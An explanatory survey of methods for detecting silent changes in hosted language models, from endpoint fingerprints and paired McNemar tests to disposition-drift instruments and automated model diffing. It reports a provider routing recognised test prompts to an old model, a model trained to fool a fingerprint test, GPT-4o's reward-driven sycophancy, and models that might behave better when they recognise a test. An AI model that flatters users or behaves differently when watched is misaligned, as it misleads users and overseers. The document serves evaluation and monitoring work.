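Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, handle repeated testing differently. Their Stability Monitor sends a fixed set of prompts to an endpoint every few hours, 800 short requests in all, and turns each response into a list of numbers that represents its content. Together, these lists form the endpoint's fingerprint. A permutation test compares each new fingerprint with the first one. The monitor combines the test results using a statistical method designed for continuous checking, and reports a change only when the accumulated evidence passes a threshold.

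This lets weak evidence build up. When the researchers changed the model, its quantisation or the software that ran it, the monitor reported a change at the next fingerprint. When they lowered the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, the monitor needed 18 fingerprints to report a change.

In November 2025, Stability Monitor tracked several providers of Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Moonshot's own endpoint stayed stable, while DeepInfra's appeared to change at almost every check. When an endpoint varies that much, it is hard to tell a new version from the service's normal variation.

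### Changes too small to find

Providers have a financial reason to quantise models, and text-based tests often miss the change. Cai and colleagues found that Model Equality Testing had a power below 0.2 against quantised versions of smaller models. It did better on larger models, but was no better than chance when the provider used the quantised version for only 20 percent of requests.

A provider can also limit which tests its customers can run. OpenAI's restrictions on GPT-6 Astra prevent customers from tracking log probabilities or setting the low temperature that makes B3IT so sensitive, so they have to rely on the less sensitive text comparisons.

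A tester who has a trusted copy of the model can do much better. The software that draws tokens starts from a number called a seed, which determines all its random choices. Karvonen and colleagues assume that the tester knows both the weights and the seed, and can therefore predict which token the provider should draw at each step. More than 98 percent of the tokens match exactly, and when one doesn't, the tester measures how far its score falls below the expected token's. 300 tokens were enough to detect 4-bit quantisation almost perfectly. Testers can use this method on open-weight models, and providers could use it to check their own services.

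Some changes that go undetected may be harmless. Cai and colleagues found that 8-bit versions usually scored about as well as the originals on standard exams.

### Changes in the infrastructure

The opposite complaint is that the tests react to changes unrelated to the model. In December 2025, Stability Monitor flagged a change at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed.

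*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes another case, in which the MMD found a difference every time it was used to compare Mistral-7B on Hugging Face's service with a local copy. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. Once the researchers restored the space, the detection rate fell to 21 percent.

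*Log Probability Tracking* argues that providers should disclose any systematic change in outputs, whatever its cause, because such changes can affect research and software that depend on the model. Two of Anthropic's bugs in 2025 support this view. One sometimes made Claude put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other sometimes prevented the software from choosing the most likely token. Neither involved a change to the weights, so a test that ignored all infrastructure changes would have missed both.

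### Providers that recognise the test

A provider that wanted to hide a change could watch for test prompts and send only those to the old model. A test that sends the letter "x" to an endpoint every hour is easy to recognize.

Zhu and colleagues designed their rank-based test to be harder to spot. It sends 100 ordinary user prompts to the provider, once each, and collects 100 answers to each prompt from a trusted local copy of the model. It scores every answer by how far down the local model's list of likely tokens the answer's tokens fall, then ranks the provider's answer to each prompt among the 100 local ones. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so the ranks should be spread evenly over many prompts. If the provider's answers consistently use tokens that are less likely under the local model, too many will rank near the top.

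The rank-based test reliably detected hidden system prompts designed to remove a model's safeguards, but it had almost no power to detect the 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral. It also requires a local copy of the model, so it doesn't work for models such as GPT-6 Astra.

Ristea and Mavroudis suggest dividing the test prompts into a public set, which lets others repeat the test, and a private set that changes over time. If a provider has prepared for the public prompts, only the private ones will reveal a change.

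### Agents' tool choices

Agents pose a further problem because some services return only an agent's tool calls, without any text. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao et al., 2026) uses these calls as a fingerprint. The test gives the model 20 tasks, such as sending an email, and several equivalent tools for each, such as Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo. It repeats each task 50 times, with the tools in random order, and records how often the model picks each tool. A permutation test then compares these frequencies with those of a trusted reference.

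AgentProv told the two models apart in all 630 pairs drawn from 36 open-weight models, and never reported a difference between a model and itself. It also distinguished nine OpenAI models from one another, using OpenAI's own API as the reference. An audit takes 1,000 requests and usually costs well under a dollar.

The researchers then kept the weights of five models fixed and added one of three system prompts: a single space, "You are a helpful assistant.", or about 50 tokens of customer-service instructions. AgentProv reported a different model in 1 of the 15 cases, or 7 percent. Model Equality Testing did so in 67 percent of cases, and the rank-based test in 53 percent.

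Wang and colleagues count all these results as false positives because they want to know whether a provider has replaced the model. A customer who wants to know whether the outputs have changed might still find the alerts useful. The text-based tests suit that customer better, while AgentProv is better for someone who suspects a substitution.

Wang and colleagues also tried to fool their own test. They trained a small Qwen model to copy a larger one's tool choices. It passed the test on tasks it had been trained on but failed on new ones, which supports Ristea and Mavroudis's case for private prompts. Sending half of the requests to the real model worked better. A provider could escape detection this way, though it would save less money.

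### From an alarm to an explanation

None of these tests can identify what changed. Parasail's customers could not have learned from the alarm alone that the cause was a failed machine rather than new weights. AgentProv can show which tasks contributed most to a difference, but not why the model now tends to choose a different tool.

The size of a difference is also a poor guide to its importance. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between the MMD and the difference in accuracy on programming problems. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) found little association between its two measures of drift and accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, although drift on one of the measures did coincide with lower success rates on long command-line tasks. Customers have to test the abilities they need directly to find out whether a change has made a model worse at them.

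## Measuring named behaviours in both versions

The most direct way to find out whether a new version is better or worse at something is a paired evaluation. Both versions answer the same prompts, and the tester scores every answer by the same rule. A shop that uses a model to decide on refunds might proceed like this:

1. The shop lists the behaviours it cares about, such as following its refund policy and replying in the customer's language.
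2. For each behaviour, it writes prompts and a scoring rule. A program can check whether the `refund` field has the right value. For something like politeness, the shop needs people or another model, known as a judge, to grade the answers.
3. It runs both versions on all the prompts with the same system prompt, tools and settings.
4. It compares the results item by item.
5. It runs the old version a second time to find out how often its answers change by chance.

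Anyone who can send requests to both versions can do this. With 1,000 prompts, the three runs produce 3,000 answers. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) reports a price of about 0.16 cents per answer for a strong judge, so grading them all would cost less than 5 dollars. Most of the expense is likely to be the time spent writing good prompts and rules. The shop should save the old version's answers, because it can't collect more once the provider has retired the model.

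The two versions can't always be tested with identical settings, because the new version may not accept all of the old version's settings. In that case, the shop has to test each version with the settings it would actually use.

### Forty failures behind a higher score

Suppose the shop tests 1,000 refund requests. The old version handles 850 of them correctly and the new one 860:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
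|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 810 | 40 |
| Old version fails | 50 | 100 |

The score has risen by one percentage point, but the new version fails 40 requests that the old one passed. These are called negative flips, and the 50 requests that only the new version passes are called positive flips. The shop can read through the 40 failures, much as a programmer reads JDiff's list of removed methods. If 30 of them concern damaged goods, the upgrade has caused a specific problem that the average score doesn't show.

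Researchers calculate the negative flip rate in two ways. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) divides the number of negative flips by the total number of items, which gives 4.0 percent here. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides it by the number of items the old version got right, which gives 4.7 percent.

To check whether the new version is better overall, the shop can use a test that Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947. The test ignores the 910 requests on which both versions passed or both failed, since they don't favour either version. If neither version were better, each of the other 90 would be equally likely to flip in either direction, like a coin toss. McNemar's statistic measures how far the flips depart from an even split:

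$$\chi^2 = \frac{(50 - 40)^2}{50 + 40} = 1.11$$

At the 5 percent level, the statistic has to exceed 3.84. A value of 1.11 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.29, so the shop cannot conclude that the new version is better. With 90 flips, it would need a split of at least 55 to 35. If the same gain had come from 10 positive flips and no negative ones, the statistic would have been 10, which is strong evidence of an improvement. The two versions' average scores are the same in both cases, so the shop needs the result for each item to run this test.

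The formula is an approximation, and some researchers use a more cautious version. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it, which would lower the shop's result to 0.9. Calculating the coin-toss probability exactly is better when there are only a few flips. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example where one method fixes 8 of another's failures and breaks 1 of its successes. The probability that nine coin tosses split at least this unevenly is 2 × (1 + 9)/512, or 0.039.

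The shop's result doesn't show that the two versions are equally good either. The 95 percent confidence interval for the gain runs from about −0.9 to +2.9 percentage points, so the new version could be slightly worse or noticeably better. The test also can't show how much has changed, because it only compares the number of gains with the number of losses. If the new version had fixed 100 requests and broken 100 others, the statistic would be 0.

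### How many flips are chance

Some of the 40 negative flips may be due to chance rather than the upgrade. Suppose the old version always gets 800 of the requests right, always gets 100 wrong, and gets the remaining 100 right half the time. Its average score is 850. If the shop runs it twice, each of the 100 uncertain requests has a one in four chance of passing the first time and failing the second, and the same chance of the reverse. Comparing the old version with itself will therefore show about 25 negative flips and 25 positive ones.

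Given this baseline, perhaps 25 of the 40 negative flips would have occurred anyway, and about 15 are due to the upgrade. The self-comparison doesn't show which 15, but the shop can look for them by repeating the 40 requests several times with each version. If the old version passes a request ten times out of ten and the new one fails it every time, the upgrade almost certainly caused the failure.

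Current models can also give different answers when a test is repeated. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, a study from October 2026, reports that Claude Opus 5 rejected 9 of the 18 flawed problems that it should have rejected in the first run, and 8 in a second. The totals are almost the same, but Opus 5 gave the same verdict on only 11 problems, so it must have stopped rejecting 4 and started rejecting 3 others. On the 18 matching problems without a flaw, its verdicts were the same both times. Chance variation can therefore differ greatly between kinds of item, and a tester should measure it separately for each behaviour.

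In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) repeated every question instead of only the flips. Small versions of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 each answered 2,000 exam questions ten times. Qwen3's accuracy was 2.8 percentage points higher overall, but by Cacioli's measure it was reliably better on 15.3 percent of the questions and reliably worse on 12.7 percent. It improved in economics, physics and psychology and got worse in law.

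Some of these changes could still be due to chance. Cacioli applied the same margin of error to every question, although answers vary most on questions that a model gets right about half the time. Cacioli also shuffled the version labels to see what chance alone would produce. The number of questions on which Qwen3 actually got worse was within the range this produced.

Cacioli also tested how well a single run at a temperature of 0 detects changes between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. The single run flagged 329 questions as changed, but the repeated runs showed that 83 of these were within normal variation. It also missed 179 of the 425 questions that had reliably changed. On many of those, the model's chance of answering correctly had changed, but its most likely answer had not switched between right and wrong.

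### Negative flips in real updates

Sheng and Lu examined six updates to open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion weights, far smaller than today's leading models. In one example, Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, while Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. In another, a teacher gives 5 classes each weekday and 8 on Saturday, and each class has 15 students who each pay 15 dollars. Qwen2.5 correctly calculated weekly earnings of 7,425 dollars. Qwen3 answered 2,925, the result of counting only one weekday's classes plus Saturday's.

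Five of the updates, all between models of similar ability, raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 percentage points. But each new model failed 10 to 17 HumanEval programming problems that its predecessor had solved. These losses were considerable, since the predecessors had solved between 43 and 125 of the 164 problems. Sheng and Lu collected only one answer per problem from each model, at a temperature of 0, and Cacioli's results suggest that some of these flips would not recur if the models answered repeatedly.

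An update that barely raises accuracy can still make a model fail many questions it used to get right. According to *MUSCLE* (2024), updates with smaller gains tend to have more negative flips. On one multiple-choice task, the step from Llama 1 to Llama 2 raised accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, with a negative flip rate of 10 percent. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text, Phi 2 scored 8 points higher than Phi 1.5, with a negative flip rate of 3 percent.

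If a client could predict the flips, it could send those questions to the old version. Sheng and Lu tried this with several signals, including the new model's confidence in its answer. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, low confidence was a good predictor among questions that the old model had answered correctly. The AUC was between 0.82 and 0.85, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. In practice, a client can't identify which of the old model's answers are correct. Over all questions, the AUC dropped to between 0.59 and 0.63, probably because the new model also has low confidence on many questions that both versions get wrong.

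For code, comparing the probabilities that the two versions assigned to the same answer often helped, but this requires access to those probabilities. No signal worked best for every task and update. Sheng and Lu then sent the riskiest 10 percent of questions back to the old model in three test cases. Only one case showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points, because the old model also got questions wrong that the new one would have answered correctly.

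### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The best-known comparison of two model versions dates from 2023. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, tested the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Two of the results for GPT-4 looked like a steep decline:

| Task | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a number is prime | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Write code that runs and passes its tests as delivered | 52% | 10% |

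GPT-3.5's prime-number score rose from 49.6 to 76.2 percent over the same period, and both of GPT-4's declines turned out to have explanations other than lost ability. Journalists had asked in headlines whether ChatGPT was getting dumber.

The drop in the coding score came from formatting. The June version surrounded its code with marks that chat windows use to display code, although the prompt had asked for the code only. The researchers passed each answer directly to a testing website, which rejected the extra text. When they removed the marks, the June version solved 70 percent of the problems, compared with 52 percent for the March version. The newer model was better at programming, but a client that ran its answers directly would have stopped working.

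The first version of the study tested only prime numbers. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) added 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 called almost every number prime, while the June version called almost every number composite. On a test made up entirely of primes, the March version would get a nearly perfect score and the June version almost zero, though neither habit involves checking for factors.

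Narayanan and Kapoor distinguished a model's capability, which is what it can do with a suitable prompt, from its behaviour, which is what it does with a given prompt. They concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but that the study contained no evidence of lost capability.

Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers in a revised version, which produced the figures of 84.0 and 51.1 percent. This does not fully answer the criticism, because they drew the numbers at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two thirds of the composite numbers in that range are even or end in 5. A program that called those numbers composite and all others prime would score about 84 percent, the same as GPT-4 in March. Narayanan and Kapoor had blocked this shortcut by leaving out numbers with factors below 30.

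The June version did not use the shortcut. It called 98.7 percent of the numbers composite, usually answering in a single word, although the prompt asked it to think step by step. Users who relied on that prompt did get worse answers. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this and note that a change in behaviour can disrupt a product as much as a loss of ability. Zou told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was hard to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

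When the researchers gave GPT-3.5 a survey of political and social opinions, 27 percent of its answers differed between the March and June versions. To measure chance variation, they also compared two runs of each version. The March runs disagreed on 2.8 percent of answers and the June runs on 7.0 percent, so chance explains only a small part of the difference.

A tester can avoid the study's two problems by including enough items for each possible answer, none solvable by an easy shortcut, and by scoring format separately from content.

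### Measuring disposition drift

Some questions used to test a new version have definite answers, such as whether a number is prime, but customers and regulators may also want to know whether the version is more willing to help with a crime. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) calls a model's stable tendencies of this kind its disposition, and a change in them disposition drift.

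Kaplan's test has three parts. Thirty questions check whether a model declines money, access or influence that its task doesn't require. Another thirty check whether it accepts being stopped or modified. The model answers six wordings of each of these questions. The third part consists of 35 harmful requests that it should refuse. A judge model classifies every answer as aligned or not, and the drift is the change in the percentage of aligned answers.

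Before looking for drift, Kaplan ran each of 40 model configurations twice on the first set of questions. The two results typically differed by about 3 percentage points, with no strong tendency in either direction. Kaplan's 95 percent confidence intervals wrongly indicated a change in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

Kaplan then calculated the smallest drift that the test would detect 80 percent of the time. For Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model that can reason before it answers, this was about 3 points on the first set of questions. With its reasoning switched off, or with Llama 3.1 8B, it was between 6.5 and 11 points. On the 35 harmful requests, the smallest detectable drift was 11 to 23 points, so the test might miss even a fairly large drop in refusals.

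Halving the smallest detectable drift takes four times as many questions. A better judge would hardly help, because the judge caused only 2 to 16 percent of the variation in the results. Comparing rates of rare behaviours takes far more data. To distinguish a misbehaviour rate of 0.4 percent from one of 0.9 percent, a tester would need about 4,000 independent answers from each version.

To see whether the test could detect a known change, Kaplan fine-tuned copies of Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers. The table shows how much less often each copy declined unnecessary resources than a copy trained only on correct medical advice:

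| Harmful share of training answers | Drift with reasoning on | Drift with reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | −4.7 points |
| 50% | −0.9 points | −15.0 points |
| 75% | −1.2 points | −30.4 points |
| 90% | −8.7 points | −36.1 points |
| 100% | −12.1 points | −42.9 points |

The copy trained on 75 percent harmful advice was indistinguishable from the one trained on correct advice when reasoning was on, but it gave an aligned answer 30 points less often when reasoning was off. In a separate run, 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the drift from 21 points to 5.

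Running both versions under the same settings isn't enough if clients use other settings. A company might test a new version with reasoning on, find no drift, and later turn reasoning off to save money. Kaplan recommends testing with reasoning on and with it off.

The results also support measuring each behaviour separately. In a preliminary run of seven aspects of alignment, the overall score did not change, although two of the seven clearly did. Harmless training can also have side effects. After Llama was fine-tuned only on correct medical advice, its refusal rate for harmful requests was 19 points lower than the original's, although Kaplan had not planned this comparison.

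Kaplan tested two small models and created the drift deliberately, so the figures don't show how much a provider's typical update changes a model's disposition. Judges also rated the questions an average of 6 out of 7 for how likely they were to come from a test rather than a real user, so a model that behaves better when it recognises a test could pass. Kaplan found no sign that this had affected the results but could not rule it out.

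### One ChatGPT model name, two months apart

A commercial model's behaviour can change a lot while its name stays the same. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) studied how OpenAI's models respond to people with delusional or conspiratorial beliefs. Another model, Kimi K2, played the user in 20-turn conversations. The researchers looked for four harmful behaviours, such as flattering the user or treating a delusion as true, and four helpful ones, such as disagreeing or suggesting professional help.

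They compared their own tests from early October 2025 with results from mid-August on the same 14 opening prompts. In August, the model behind `gpt-5-chat-latest` showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour. In October, the balance was roughly reversed.

The exact ratios are uncertain because each round had only 14 conversations, and the researchers did not repeat the August test on the August model to measure chance variation. But GPT-4o scored about the same in both rounds, so a change in the test is unlikely to have caused GPT-5's reversal. The name `gpt-5-chat-latest` was an alias, so OpenAI could put a different model behind it. A safety report on that name from August would have been badly out of date by October.

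The reversal was an improvement, though people who used the ChatGPT website may have had a different experience. In the October tests, GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the website. For GPT-5 the difference was smaller, with more harmful behaviour on the website. OpenAI offers these API models so that developers can test the ones in ChatGPT, but Kirgis and colleagues conclude that testing through the API is a poor substitute for testing the website.

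### When the judge changes

If a new version's scores are lower than the old version's scores from six months ago, the judge may have become stricter since then. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five version updates to models that grade essays. All five changed how severe the grading was, in no consistent direction.

Changing the judge can shift the scores or, worse, make them too uniform to distinguish what is being graded. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three judges grade the same machine learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5, a difference that a tester could largely correct by adjusting the scores. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93 percent of the proposals the same score, so no adjustment could recover the differences between them. Its comments were still specific to each proposal, so someone who read a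 few might have thought the judge was working normally.

The simplest precaution is to keep the old version's answers and have a single judge grade both sets at the same time. If the judge is too generous, it will usually be too generous to both versions, and the error largely cancels out. This doesn't help if the judge can't recognise the behaviour that changed. Zhang and Yang therefore suggest testing a new judge on about 200 gradings of known examples before relying on it.

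Companies that monitor a product continuously can't always grade everything again. Li therefore has the judge regularly regrade some of a fixed set of answers that people have already scored. Because the answers never change, a change in the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones must come from the judge. When Li replaced one Gemini judge with another, the method detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the product.

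### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Even with a reliable judge and thousands of prompts, this method cannot detect a change in a behaviour that nobody chose to measure. OpenAI encountered this problem with the GPT-4o update it released on 24 and 25 April 2025, which made the model unusually agreeable. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

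OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company checked the update before launch. OpenAI tested the model's mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and ran safety evaluations that focused mainly on malicious users. The results generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it.

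None of the evaluations that OpenAI required before a launch measured sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or the users' interests. OpenAI's staff had already been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged it.

The A/B test was poorly suited to finding the problem. It relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had added the same kind of rating as a reward in the model's training. A model trained to win approval will tend to get good ratings, even if it wins them through flattery. OpenAI believes the new reward, together with other changes that had each looked beneficial, weakened the main training signal that had limited sycophancy.

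The only warning came from some of OpenAI's expert testers, who were not using a scoring rule. They said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update anyway because the measured results were positive, and later called this the wrong decision. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

OpenAI has since said that it would add sycophancy to its launch evaluations and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when test scores are good. It also acknowledged that it can't predict every problem, and that some changes, such as a shift in tone, may show up only when people use the model.

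## Searching outputs for changes nobody listed

OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in April 2025, but a patient reader comparing answers from the old and new GPT-4o might have noticed the flattery. Several research groups have tried to automate this comparison. Their tools look for systematic differences between two models without a list of what to look for, and describe them in ordinary language. Researchers call this model diffing. According to LessWrong's *Model Diffing*, Anthropic's interpretability team popularised the term by suggesting that, "just as we review software in terms of incremental diffs", people might review a model by looking at what has changed since the previous one.

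Even providers could use such a list. In 2024, Willison quoted OpenAI's Ted Sanders on why the company's release notes did not describe how each model differed from the previous one. "Often we don't exactly know what will come out," Sanders wrote, adding that OpenAI did not want to give customers false confidence.

LMdiff, an early tool from 2021, coloured the words of a text according to how differently two models predicted them, and users had to interpret the result. Newer tools generate written descriptions of the differences. Most need only the models' answers, so customers can use them on hosted models.

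### From pairs of answers to a list

Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *VibeCheck*, describe differences as scales, such as one from formal to friendly. Their tool, also called VibeCheck, works in three stages:

1. GPT-4o reads 20 prompts with both models' answers, five at a time, and proposes scales on which the answers differ. The tool keeps the scales that come up most often.
2. For each scale, two cheaper models act as judges and decide which answer in a pair ranks higher. Each judge sees every pair in both orders, and the tool counts a tie if the verdict depends on the order. It then discards scales on which the judges rarely agree or the models hardly differ.
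3. The tool collects the pairs for which these scales fail to identify which model wrote which answer, and searches them for new scales.

Dunlap and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B was friendlier and funnier than GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and commented less on ethics. A simple classifier using the scales from the first round could identify which model had written an answer 69 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent using ten generic scales that GPT-4o had listed in advance. Repeating the search raised accuracy to 80 percent after three rounds.

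The researchers also compared VibeCheck's findings with those of people. In an earlier study, 200 annotators had compared GPT-3.5's answers with human ones and noted ten differences. VibeCheck found most of them but missed that GPT-3.5 sometimes invented facts. This omission is serious but understandable, because an invented fact can look just like a real one to a reader who doesn't know the subject.

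Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, built a similar pipeline that reads far more answers. They sent both models 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and processed the answers as follows:

1. For each prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash lists the differences between the two answers, such as "Model A is wordier".
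2. A program replaces the models' names with a placeholder, converts each statement into numbers that represent its meaning, and groups similar statements. "Model A is wordier" and "Model B is wordier" therefore end up in the same group.
3. Gemini summarises each group as one hypothesis, such as "gives longer answers".
4. The program counts which model the statements in the group were about. If 80 out of 100 called Model B wordier, the hypothesis becomes "Model B gives longer answers". If neither model reaches 65 percent, the program drops the group.

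A judge model then removes any hypothesis that doesn't fit the answers it came from. StringSight, a free tool from VibeCheck's lead author, follows much the same steps and has a web interface.

### Frequency and accuracy

Kempf and colleagues held back 500 other prompts for testing, because a hypothesis that fits 1,000 pairs of answers may still fail on new ones. For each pair of answers to these prompts, the judge decides whether Model A or Model B shows the behaviour more strongly, or whether the hypothesis doesn't apply. The judge isn't told which model the hypothesis names.

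Let $n$ be the number of pairs, $n_+$ the number in which the judge picks the model that the hypothesis names, and $n_-$ the number in which it picks the other one. Then

$$\text{frequency} = \frac{n_+ + n_-}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{n_+}{n_+ + n_-}$$

Suppose the hypothesis is that Model B uses more tables. If the judge sees a difference in 60 of the 500 pairs and picks Model B in 57 of them, the frequency is 12 percent and the accuracy is 95 percent.

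VibeCheck combines the two in a single score, $(n_+ - n_-)/n$. Kempf and colleagues use two invented hypotheses to show why such a score can mislead. The first applies to 10 percent of prompts and always identifies the right model. The second applies to every prompt but identifies the right model only 55 percent of the time. Both score 0.1, but the first could describe a rare and serious fault, and the second is barely better than chance.

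### Harmful advice and extra tables

The researchers first tried the pipeline on a model organism, which is a model that someone has deliberately given a known behaviour in order to test detection methods. This one was a small Qwen2.5 model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Such training can also make a model give harmful advice on other subjects. Among the pipeline's hypotheses about the fine-tuned model were these:

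| Hypothesis | Accuracy | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| It gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 100% | 3.4% |
| Its answers are much shorter | 94.2% | 82.6% |
| It invents facts or details | 71.3% | 39.1% |

A frequency of 3.4 percent means 17 of the 500 prompts. The judge picked the fine-tuned model all 17 times, which is good evidence of a real difference, although the 95 percent confidence interval for the accuracy runs from about 80 to 100 percent. VibeCheck uses 20 pairs in each round, and a random sample of that size would have an even chance of containing no harmful advice.

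The most important finding for safety was the rarest of the three. A report sorted by frequency would have put answer length first. The difference in length was also real, with the fine-tuned model's answers averaging 68 tokens, compared with 496 for the original.

Kempf and colleagues then compared the stable release of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a commercial model, with a preview from September 2025. The pipeline found that the preview used more tables and headings, a change Google had not documented. The researchers confirmed this by counting. The share of answers with a table had risen from 0.7 to 13.9 percent, and the share with formulas in LaTeX, a typesetting language, from 5.2 to 11.1 percent. A shop that switched to the preview and displayed answers as plain text would have shown customers tables as rows of vertical bars and hyphens.

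Other hypotheses about Gemini were less reliable. The average accuracy was 63 percent, compared with more than 87 percent for the model organisms. A customer who received this list would need to check each entry's accuracy before acting on it.

### Reading answers through a sparse autoencoder

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) use sparse autoencoders instead of asking a language model to compare every pair, in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. When a language model reads a text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to describe each list using a few features from a large collection. Many features correspond to something recognisable, such as a mention of dogs.

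The method needs access to the activations of only one model, the reader, which can process text from any other model. Jiang and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B as the reader, with an autoencoder that had about 61,500 labelled features. For each answer, their program records which features are active. If a feature for clarifying questions is active in 30 percent of the new version's answers and 10 percent of the old version's, the difference is 20 percentage points. A language model then relabels the features with the largest differences and summarises them.

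The researchers used the method to compare five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5. Each generation mentioned trade-offs or criticisms more often than the last. From GPT-4.1 onwards, the models began to offer personalised follow-ups, such as exploring a particular detail. When asked to play a character, GPT-5 almost always gave objects human traits. The method cost between a half and an eighth as much as the language-model pipelines the researchers built for comparison, partly because the program can reuse an answer's features in later comparisons.

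Kempf and colleagues tested this method alongside their own. They gave the reader each prompt as well as the answer, because "Yes, you should do it" means something different after "Should I help my friend?" than after "Should I hurt my friend?" The two methods had similar accuracy and frequency overall, but the autoencoder's descriptions tended to be narrower. For example, the language-model pipeline reported that Gemini used tables, while the autoencoder method reported more vertical bars and hyphens. One of the autoencoder method's hypotheses about the harmful Qwen model concerned connecting words such as "as" and "or" in sentences that encouraged harmful actions, which a reviewer could easily have skipped as a point about grammar.

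The collection of features also limits what this method can find. Jiang and colleagues say that Goodfire, which built the autoencoder, had removed many features related to harmful content. Without them, the method could be worse at finding the changes that a safety reviewer most wants to know about.

*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to find kinds of text that one model predicts better than another. For every word in a large collection of documents, it combines a numerical description of the word's context with the probability that each model gave the word. The autoencoder finds groups of similar words in similar contexts, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet labels the groups in which the probabilities differ most. For example, larger versions of Llama 2 and OLMo 2 were better at predicting archaic spelling. Versions trained for chat were better at predicting dialogue but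 worse on the collection as a whole.

BehaviorBox can reveal differences that an average would hide, but it measures how well a model predicts existing text, not what it would write for a user. It also requires the probability of every word in a text, which many hosted models don't provide. Kempf and colleagues tried using probabilities to find the places in answers where two Gemini versions differed most. These were mainly formatting choices, such as whether to put one dollar sign or two around a formula. Other methods, including *Diff Mining* (2026), compare two models' token scores or internal activations and so need deeper access.

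### Agents that write their own prompts

A fixed set of prompts can miss a change that only unusual requests bring out. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes an alternative in which a language model chooses the prompts as it goes along:

1. The agent receives one starting prompt, such as a request for a haiku about a rainy Monday, and an instruction to assume that the two models are identical until it has strong evidence against this.
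2. It sends prompts to both models and can request up to five answers at a time from each.
3. If it notices a pattern, it states a hypothesis and writes new prompts that might disprove it. It has up to ten turns.
4. It reports what differs and when, or that it found no difference.

The researchers ran the agent 50 times on each pair of models, with a different starting prompt each time, and got nearly 50 findings per pair. Gemini 3.1 Pro then selected the three most interesting. They included the following:

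- Gemini 2.5 Pro frequently added suicide helplines to its refusals of requests about weapons or violence. Gemini 3 Pro offered them only when the user mentioned self-harm.
- Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite ended every answer with a line break, even when the prompt told it not to. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did not.
- Gemini 3 Flash always met exact word counts, while Gemini 2.5 Flash often missed them.
- Asked for a short story about a brave member of some profession, Gemini 3 Flash wrote only about men and often named them Elias Thorne. Gemini 2.5 Flash varied both the sex and the name.

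Few people would have thought to test for Elias Thorne. The findings also include when each difference occurs, which helps a customer decide whether it matters. For example, an invisible line break could cause a failure in a program that checks whether an answer is exactly "yes", but a person reading the answer wouldn't notice it.

The evidence for these findings is weaker than for the tables in Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Google DeepMind spot-checked them but did not report how many of the nearly 50 findings for each pair of models were correct. When an agent reports that a model meets a word count every time, it has observed this on only a small number of prompts.

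To check for false findings, the researchers also gave the agent two copies of the same model, and it seldom reported a difference. At the 5 percent significance level set in its instructions, 50 runs would produce two or three false findings on average. The rate could be higher in practice, because an agent can try several ideas in one run and report the one that happened to work. Google DeepMind expects fewer false findings if a separate agent tests each hypothesis.

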